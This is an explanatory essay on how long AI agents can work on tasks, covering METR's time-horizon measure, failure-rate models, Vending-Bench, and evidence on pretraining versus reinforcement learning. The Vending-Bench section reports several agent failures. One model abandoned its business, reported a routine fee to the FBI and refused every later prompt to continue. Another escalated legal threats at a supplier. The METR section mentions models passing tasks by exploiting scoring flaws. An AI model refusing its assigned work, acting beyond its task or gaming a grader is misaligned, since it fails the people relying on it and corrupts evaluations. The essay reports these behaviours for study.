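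Adding numbers is far simpler than real work, and the researchers accept that success at it is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks. Another comparison suggests that written reasoning also helps with tasks other than arithmetic. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5.5, without written reasoning, has a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes. That time limit for frontier models has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. With reasoning and tools, the best public models reach 27 hours on the software tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used, though the two sets of tasks are very different.

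### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) applied the accumulating-error argument to time in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, as radioactivity does with time, and METR's 50% time horizon would be its half-life. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

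Ord's model also predicts how far an agent can go at higher levels of reliability:

horizon at success rate p = 50% horizon × ln(p)/ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is therefore about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours could do tasks only up to 23 minutes long with 99% reliability.

When Ord wrote the paper, METR's best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise in the data. The ratios for later models are further off. GPT-5 had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, as the LessWrong user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a ratio of 0.18. Claude Opus 4.6's were about 12 hours and 70 minutes, a ratio of 0.10.

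Part of this decline comes from the way METR fits its curves. Models occasionally fail very short tasks, and METR explains that these failures flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR recalculated the Opus 4.6 figures as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon became 9 hours and the 80% horizon just over 2 hours. This raises the ratio above 0.2, still well below Ord's prediction.

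In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He did so after seeing a reanalysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change during a task. Under this curve, an agent's success rate on a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power (t/T)^k, where T is its 50% horizon. The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Every model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, and the value for people was about 0.37.

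| | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 1/69 | about 1/1,200 | about 1/93,000 |
| Success at twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success at eight times the 50% horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

If the failure rate falls over the course of a task, agents do better on very long tasks than Ord first calculated, and worse on short ones. The 27-hour model's 99% horizon shrinks from 23 minutes to about a minute and a half. That figure is very uncertain. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and Ord reports that it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer than the Weibull curve does. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

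In METR's original data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. A constant failure rate would give 0.4% success at 12 hours. (Ord's 2025 paper gives 6.25%, which does not follow from his formula.) People may be better than models at correcting earlier mistakes, as Ord suggests. But the data combine people of different ability, and those who succeed on long tasks are mostly the more able ones. This would make the failure rate seem to fall even if it were constant for each person.

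Differences between tasks can produce the same illusion for AI agents, and there is good evidence of such differences. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks of this length are close to GPT-5's 50% horizon. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, a model would pass six out of six attempts at a task less than 2% of the time. Many of GPT-5's failures were therefore due to something about the particular tasks rather than random slips.

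*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord's 2025 paper, builds a model on this possibility. In it, the hardest step decides the outcome, and a longer task is more likely to include a very hard step because it has more steps. A language model that succeeds half the time on tasks of one length would succeed a third of the time on tasks twice as long, compared with a quarter under Ord's constant failure rate. The post concedes that its model leaves out failures on easier steps, just as Ord's leaves out recovery from small errors. Ord replied that he would prefer a model with a series of steps of varying difficulty, all of which the agent has to pass.

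The time a task takes a human is also an uneven guide to its difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with task length. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, an agent that passes 90% of two-minute tasks should pass only 21% of half-hour ones. A constant failure rate therefore describes this range poorly, and the range contains many of the tasks that earlier models failed.

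### Running a simulated business

Most of METR's tasks test technical skill as well as endurance. Backlund and Petersson (2025), of Andon Labs, designed *Vending-Bench* to test endurance with work in which every step is easy. A model runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers with a search engine, orders goods by email, sets prices, and instructs a second agent to stock the machine and collect the cash. Another model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula determines sales from price, weather and day of the week. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the model cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the final value of the model's cash and stock.

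Each model had five runs. One person also played for five hours without any preparation.

| | Average final worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 16% |

In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked the average sales of each product and discovered that it sold more at weekends, which the human player had missed. In its worst runs it sold nothing. Many collapses began when a supplier's email gave a delivery date and the model tried to stock the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived. It could have waited or tried again later, but it treated the failed attempt as a crisis.

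In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced after such a failure that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the model reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime, and it refused every later prompt to continue, with $476 still in its account. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock only once, before the goods came, and accused the supplier of keeping its money. Its legal threats escalated until it gave the supplier one second to pay. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its actions in words instead of issuing the commands, and continued for about 1,300 messages. A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up on its business, but hundreds of messages later it looked again at the date on an old email, worked out that its goods had arrived, and started selling.

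LeCun's argument does not describe these collapses well. The first mistake was easy to correct, but the model's long series of responses to it ruined the business. Self-conditioning is a plausible explanation, since messages about a failed business make up more and more of the text the model has to continue. Backlund and Petersson did not test this by replacing the transcript with a calmer one, as Sinha and colleagues' method would allow.

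Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that Andon Labs released later. The model runs the machine for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end. Vending-Bench 2 is still an unusually long test. A slide from a 2026 talk by Petersson (AI Engineer, 2026) lists 2,000 turns for it and 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks shown.

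Andon Labs estimates that a person with a strong strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, and Epoch AI reports that even the leading models make only a small fraction of that. This target is much more demanding than the $844 an unprepared player earned in the first version. A low balance also does not mean that a model lost its way, because it may have run the business consistently all year but paid too much for its stock. *AutoVend* (2026), a larger test of the same kind, points out that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails.

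### Limited memory and external notes

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a task produces more text than fits, the software running the model has to drop or summarise older material. In the first version of *Vending-Bench*, the model saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, although the models tested could accept from 100,000 to 2 million. The history typically reached this limit after about 50 simulated days. The model could also save information in a scratchpad and two databases and read it later. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the second version, gives a limit of 69,000 tokens and describes tools for notes and reminders.

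Backlund and Petersson concluded that memory limits did not cause the collapses. Across nine models, the day the memory filled up was only weakly correlated with the day sales stopped (0.167). Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling an average of 51 days after its memory was full, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its memory filled. This is good evidence that the growing length of the input was not the main problem. It is weaker evidence against forgetting, because seven of the nine models stopped selling only after their memory had filled, which is when old information begins to disappear.

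GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of history than with 10,000. A longer history contains more irrelevant detail and keeps old mistakes in context for longer.

Notes can preserve facts that would otherwise drop out of the model's context window. The human player wrote down suppliers' email addresses and account numbers, and a model with a short memory could do the same. But GPT-4o mini used its notes about equally often regardless of the size of its memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never read any of them, though writing them may have helped it reason. Notes also cannot correct a model's misunderstandings, so Haiku would not have benefited from recording its mistaken belief that its supplier was a thief.

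The AI Futures Project saw similar problems in 2025 when Claude played Pokémon. The model spent hours wandering through levels that a person could finish in minutes, lost track of its location and repeated what it had already done. The group argues that people manage long projects by using memory, organisation and planning together, so they can work on one stage at a time.

A model can do something similar if it finishes a stage, writes a short summary of its progress, and starts the next stage with only that summary. Sinha and colleagues tried an extreme form of this by deleting the earlier turns from the transcript, and accuracy improved significantly because the model no longer had its old errors to imitate. They point out that this works only because each step of their task requires just the previous total. In a software project, a later step may depend on a detail that the model left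 out of its summary because it seemed unimportant.

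## How long are the tasks that models now finish, and what do sceptics dispute?

In November 2026, METR reported that the best public models could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Those tasks come with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. Models do much worse on the everyday research work of AI companies, where their horizon is probably about two hours, judging by OpenAI's figures. Sceptics give different reasons for this gap and disagree about whether it will close in a few years or a few decades.

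### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They timed people with relevant expertise on 66 new short tasks and on two collections of longer ones, HCAST and RE-Bench. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR has since enlarged the collection, but the method is the same:

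1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the length is four hours. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses estimates.
2. A model attempts each task six times. Reviewers then look for runs in which it passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct the scores.
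3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed at 80% of tasks of 6.75 hours and 20% of tasks of 108 hours.

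METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault and the next step depends on what the programmer has already tried. METR does not count a set of separate short tasks, such as a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, as one long task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

METR times people who have never seen the project. It compares them to new employees or freelancers, and expects that someone who already knew the code would finish sooner. A 27-hour task is therefore one that takes a capable newcomer 27 hours.

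### How certain the 27-hour figure is

METR needed new tasks to measure the latest models because it considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable when measured on the old tasks. Kinniment and colleagues used the new tasks to get the 27-hour figure and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with about seven months between 2019 and 2025. If the faster pace continues, public models will reach a horizon of 167 hours, or a month of full-time work, around September 2027. Under METR's original trend, they would reach it in 2030.

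The pace of progress is better established than any one model's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In notes on the measure's limitations, one of the main researchers on METR's original study writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. A larger task set that METR (2026) released in January lowered the top of that interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and had estimated the times for the rest. A consistent error in those estimates could make progress look faster or slower than it is.

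*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but individual horizons changed more. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's timings were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3.

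An error of that size would put the 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.3 in little more than four months, so the error would shift the date at which models reach a given length by only about that much. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If so, their quick times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, which might bias the doubling time.

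### Does the horizon measure length at all?

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, but tasks that take people a long time can be hard for reasons other than length. METR largely accepts this. Models finish tasks faster than people in large part because they take fewer steps. A programmer may write a function, run it, look something up and revise it, while a model often writes it correctly on the first try. A task that takes a person 27 hours may therefore require a model to stay coherent over far fewer steps than the person, which makes the model's success weaker evidence of long-horizon skills.

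*Against the METR graph*, an article from the news outlet Transformer, disputes the broader conclusion people draw from the chart, that models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the original collection contained so few long tasks that a model could gain hours of measured horizon by solving a handful more, through luck or training aimed at similar tasks. The post also argues that much of the trend comes from the curve METR assumes. Accuracy on HCAST alone predicts the trend, so a steady rise in an ordinary test score would appear on METR's chart as exponential growth.

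Fithian partly supports this objection. Since difficulty hardly rises for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, a model that goes from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks has improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both have multiplied their horizon by ten. Outside that flat region, he found that multiplying task length by a given factor adds roughly the same amount of difficulty each time. The best models passed the one-hour mark in 2025, so the flat region cannot explain their progress since then. His October analysis predates METR's new tasks, and nobody has shown that this relationship holds at 27 hours.

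The time a task takes a human can also be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer test uses freelance programming jobs with real prices. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate, and METR's author does not know why.

The 2026 results make it hard to argue that the trend comes from a few lucky tasks. Sceptics can still object that the horizon measures difficulty more than endurance. METR's rule against divisible tasks partly addresses this, because a model that debugs a system through many dependent repairs must keep track of what it has done.

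### Success where checking is cheap

A computer can check within minutes whether a program passes its tests, but nobody can judge that quickly whether a research direction was a good choice. METR's scoring and much of the reinforcement learning that companies use to train models depend on such quick checks. A METR author points out that anything a computer can grade can become training material. Computer-graded tests therefore tend to overstate how well models do other work, unless their designers make them more realistic than the companies' own training tasks.

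The AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, especially on programming tasks that are easy to verify. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, when he was writing, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours. He estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, down from 185 in 2024. Faster progress came a year later, and METR's latest doubling time is about 110 days, though this estimate also comes from tasks with checkable answers.

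Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

METR's November tests included work of the second kind. In one task, models had to design a new AI evaluation. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review reporting, METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at evaluation design. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult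 to establish.

### What happens inside AI companies

OpenAI has published success rates for research tasks that its own staff delegated to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the shares that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

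The October figures are far below what METR's 27-hour horizon would suggest. In September, OpenAI had announced that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Success on tasks that long is not yet typical, since the agents in the table failed about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

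These rates allow a rough estimate of a time horizon for real work. Ord used a Weibull curve in which the failure rate falls as a task goes on. The curve has two adjustable numbers, so the two success rates for each month in the table are enough to fit it. Assuming tasks fall in the middle of each range, the 50% horizon was about 35 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October. That is a twelfth of METR's figure, but the rise between the two months implies a doubling time of about 3.7 months, almost exactly the pace METR found on its checkable tasks.

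The match may be partly a coincidence. Two points are too few to test whether the curve fits, and the March estimate lies well outside the range of the data. OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed, so researchers may just have learned what to delegate. But the figures give no evidence that performance on real work is flat while test scores rise.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that charts based on METR's measure are badly misleading, using the same OpenAI data and similar data published by Google. He compares horizons at an 80% success rate. For METR's side, he takes scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and converts them into time horizons. For the same models, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most advanced models on 1 September, he gets 26.7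 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

Those ratios imply that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is plausible, since the Weibull calculation gives about 10 minutes for October. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is less well supported, because METR's measured 27 hours is a horizon at 50% success. With the failure pattern that Ord found typical of AI agents, the 80% horizon would be about four hours. The gap would then be a factor of about 20, which is smaller than any of Naam's ratios but still large. Naam discusses several objections, including that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible.

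Ease of checking does not fully explain the unevenness. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a finished model. A computer can test whether that software gives the right output, so something else must make the work hard, perhaps how much an engineer has to know about the rest of the system.

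OpenAI's researchers complained to interviewers about agents' research judgement. They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Models' judgement is still weaker than their programming, but it seems to be improving too.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

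Epoch AI has tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. In an early attempt, the researcher Anson Ho gave AI a selection of his tasks, and it failed all of them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, expanded this into a collection of work Epoch does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The model has to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Staff grade the result by hand against a rubric based on the standard they expect of each other. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

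In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six recent models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. A model can have a high average and still fail that standard on every task, because one wrong figure or missed conclusion can make a good-looking report unusable. The best result was on a data-centre analysis, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

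On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a serious weakness on long projects, because a model that cannot find the flaws in a draft gains little from reviewing it.

Epoch is a small organisation with its own standards for good work, so its scores may not apply to other employers. Still, the test shows that models can fall short on tasks much smaller than ones they have completed elsewhere.

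### Do long projects only look long?

Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Claude ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had about 535,000 lines, and the port took 11 days with one engineer supervising.

The port would have taken a person far more work than a typical task in Epoch's collection, but it was a different kind of work. An agent could see from the original program what each part should do, translate a piece, run it and compare its behaviour with the old version. Bun's designers had already made the decisions with lasting effects on a large program, such as how to divide it into parts. In Epoch's tasks, models had to decide what was worth investigating and which results mattered.

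Sceptics can therefore argue that a model finishes a project like this by completing thousands of short tasks, without exercising judgement over a long period. Yet even a port requires some long-range judgement. Zig and Rust manage memory differently, so a poor early choice about how parts of the program share data could force an agent to redo much of the work later. But an engineer was there to notice such problems, and the published totals do not show how much of the long-range judgement came from that engineer.

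One reply is that most long human projects are like this too. Cotra expects longer projects to divide more easily, in which case being able to do them in pieces is most of what anyone needs. AI Productivity quotes her as saying that above 100 hours "the whole concept of time horizon starts to break down". A project of several months is usually a collection of tasks, and its measured length depends on where one task ends and the next begins.

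The Bun port shows that agents working in short steps can complete a very large project when its goal is fixed and they can check their progress along the way. Because the port does not show whether they could have designed Bun, a better test of long-range judgement would have agents build a program of similar size with no earlier version to copy, and then measure how easily other programmers could extend it a year later.

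### Learning on the job

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models can't learn from their mistakes on the job as employees usually can, and that this ability matters more to an employer than raw skill. He compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and writing notes for the next, who can't learn to play from notes alone, however good they are.

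Patel repeated the argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Companies were spending heavily to train models on specific skills, such as using particular office software. If models were about to learn like people, he reasoned, they could learn those skills at work, and companies would not need to teach them in advance.

METR's results since then have little bearing on this, because its tasks are self-contained and both the person and the model start without prior context. The comparison therefore leaves out the advantage an employee has over a newcomer from months of conversations and familiarity with the code. That omission may partly explain why agents do so much worse on OpenAI's internal work than on METR's tasks, though its effect cannot be separated from that of the other differences using OpenAI's figures.

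Defenders of current methods reasonably reply that a model can read an entire project's documentation in minutes, keep notes between sessions and receive written corrections, and that companies release better models every few months. That may be enough for many jobs, even if it is not learning in Patel's sense. Deciding between the two views would take a different kind of experiment, in which an agent works on one project for several months with regular feedback and researchers compare its success rate on new tasks at the beginning and the end. If the agent's results improved as much as a new employee's would, with no change to the underlying model, Patel's objection would be much weaker.

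### How far off is the automation of whole jobs?

Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI agents, argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that full automation of remote work is probably decades away. Remote work covers everything a person can do through a computer, so automating all of it is much harder than completing most of METR's tasks.

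In METR's own comparisons across fields, models' time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software. But their horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models had trouble making out what was on it.

A hundredfold gap is fewer than seven doublings, so closing it need not take decades. METR found similar exponential trends in the other fields it examined. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a field that is 40 to 100 times behind would reach today's software horizon in about 19 to 24 months. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would take three to four years. Differences in starting point alone therefore do not support Erdil's forecast.

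A METR researcher notes that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and models reach that level only on far shorter tasks. Most projects that last for months also involve collaboration, which METR's tasks leave out. It is also unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean that a model does as well as an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it needs no manager at all.

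Forecasts this far ahead also depend on whether growth in the horizon speeds up. In the AI Futures Project's model, one number controls how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. According to METR's author, changing that number alone can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. The 2026 results favour the earlier part of that range for software, because the doubling time has roughly halved. They are much weaker evidence about jobs made up of meetings, negotiation and decisions that nobody can score.

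Even in software, the human work does not shrink in proportion as the horizon grows. If a better model needs help half as often, the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated, and each may take a person longer to sort out. To know how much time the model saves, an employer would have to record how long staff spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and fixing errors. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, which gives a rough idea of how they value agents against staff, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

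## How much of this ability comes from pretraining, and how much from reinforcement learning?

We cannot tell from today's best agents whether next-token prediction is enough for long tasks, because their developers also trained them with reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. An agent that completes programming work that would take a person 27 hours may have learned how from the code and bug reports it read in pretraining, from practising repairs and receiving a score at the end, or from both. Pretraining text can now also include agent records like those in *No Second Run*, which makes the two sources harder to separate.

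People who ask whether pretraining is enough may have any of three claims in mind:

- Pretraining suffices. A model that predicts text well enough can already do long tasks, and needs at most a little tuning to bring the ability out.
- Pretraining makes long training cheap. The model still has to practise tasks with many steps, but it needs far less practice than a model that starts from nothing.
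- Pretraining contributes little. It supplies language and facts, while planning, checking and recovering from errors come almost entirely from practice.

Cotra's 2022 GPT-N hypothesis was a version of the claim that pretrained models need little further training on long tasks. It allowed for a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

The early part of METR's series comes closest to a record of pretraining alone, because Kwa, West and colleagues tested models going back to 2019, before developers commonly trained language models on long episodes.

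| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | Main training after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | None |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds | None |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds | Instruction tuning |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 5 minutes | Instruction tuning, with reinforcement learning on single replies |

The horizon doubled roughly every seven months over about four years. The long-run trend therefore began before anyone was training these models to act for hours.

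Only GPT-2 and GPT-3 show the effect of pretraining by itself, though, and tasks of two to nine seconds are too short to test long work. For example, one three-second task is to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script (a small program made of typed commands), which requires only one piece of knowledge. The rise from two seconds to nine shows that a better predictor knows more, but not that it can carry out a plan.

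GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could do tasks that look more like work, but OpenAI had tuned both to follow instructions. That tuning alone could have let them complete longer tasks, because a model without it may respond to a task description by writing more task descriptions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) suggests that the tuning added little knowledge. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before reinforcement learning and 74.0% after it. Exam questions are also short, so this comparison doesn't show how the tuning affected performance on tasks that require several actions.

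GPT-4's five-minute horizon at 50% success is also a fragile estimate. At 80% success, its horizon was only about a minute, according to the AI Futures Project. Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small difference in skill could have moved the 50% figure by several minutes. Five minutes was also not far beyond the length of the episodes GPT-4 had trained on, since a single 300-word reply takes about a minute and a half in Cotra's subjective time. The early series shows that next-token prediction and some tuning on short episodes were enough to go from seconds to minutes, but not that pretraining is enough for tasks that take hours.

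### The faster trend since 2024

Time horizons have grown about twice as fast since 2024 than before. *METR Time Horizons* recounts that METR noticed the change in its first report on the measure but had data on only six recent models. Later data confirmed the change, with a doubling time of about 3.5 months for the newer models.

In a passage quoted by the AI Futures Project, METR suggested that time horizons had grown faster because companies had begun using reinforcement learning to train models to take many actions in a row, scoring only the outcome. METR thought this training might lengthen horizons with less computing than pretraining does, in which case fast growth would continue. But the early gains might also have been easy ones that nobody could repeat. A comment under *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues for a one-time gain, on the grounds that reinforcement learning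 started out tiny compared with pretraining, so companies could increase it very quickly until the two were about the same size. If the acceleration ended there, it would bring the old trend forward by less than a year in total.

The doubling time was still about 3.6 months in November 2026, so the acceleration had lasted longer than that comment suggested it would. But reinforcement learning may not still have been the cause, because OpenAI's pretraining had also started to improve quickly by then.

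Timing alone is weak evidence because, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out, several things changed within a few months of each other. Companies used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and developers let them use more computation for each answer. One detail does favour reinforcement learning. Progress sped up on three of Epoch AI's four measures of capability, but not on an index based on a test called WeirdML V2. That test gives a model five chances to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If models had become better in general, progress on that index should have sped up too.

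The blogger nostalgebraist compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's progress on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced its reasoning models. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. An industry-wide cause, such as better chips, should have affected both companies at about the same time. The delay would be explained if each company scaled up reinforcement learning when it was ready. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to help from its own coding agents, and the scores alone cannot rule that out.

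### New abilities or more reliable ones

Controlled comparisons can give better evidence, because researchers can test the same pretrained model before and after reinforcement learning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checked answers. They measured success with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of the model's k attempts is right.

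Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. Reinforcement learning raises that rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. With one attempt at each problem, the base model's average success rate is 2% and the trained model's is 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model has a 99% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model solves only one.

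Yue and colleagues compared base models with models trained with reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On a mathematics test called Minerva, the base version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly made models more likely to reach solutions they could already produce, but that fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve.

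One objection is that a model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the correct one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. On that measure, the trained models stayed ahead of the base models even when k, the number of attempts, was large.

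Another objection is that the training was too short. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) report that a small model trained for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems solved some that the base model failed to solve however many times it tried. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) studied when this happens, using synthetic problems so that they knew exactly what the model had seen in pretraining. Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to solve a problem within 128 attempts only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were hard but not out of reach. Skills carried over to unfamiliar settings only if pretraining had included at least a little material from those settings.

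These results favour a mixed answer for problems that take one written solution. On long tasks, it becomes harder to distinguish a new ability from a more reliable one. If a task has 100 steps and each has to be right, a model with 90% accuracy per step finishes once in about 38,000 attempts, while a model with 99% accuracy finishes 37% of the time. Someone who measured only single steps would say that training had made an existing skill more reliable, but to an employer, the model can now often do a job it could not do before. A base model that succeeds once in 38,000 attempts technically has the ability, but nobody can use it without an automatic check that takes little compute and can pick out the one success.

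Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior the model already produces sometimes, and pretraining supplies those occasional successes. Yue and colleagues' result therefore supports the claim that pretraining makes later training efficient more than the claim that pretraining is enough on its own.

### Learning from rare long solutions

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail how occasional successes become reliable. The task is parity, in which the model reads a list of numbers, each +1 or −1, and has to give their product. For the list −1, +1, +1, −1, +1, the answer is +1.

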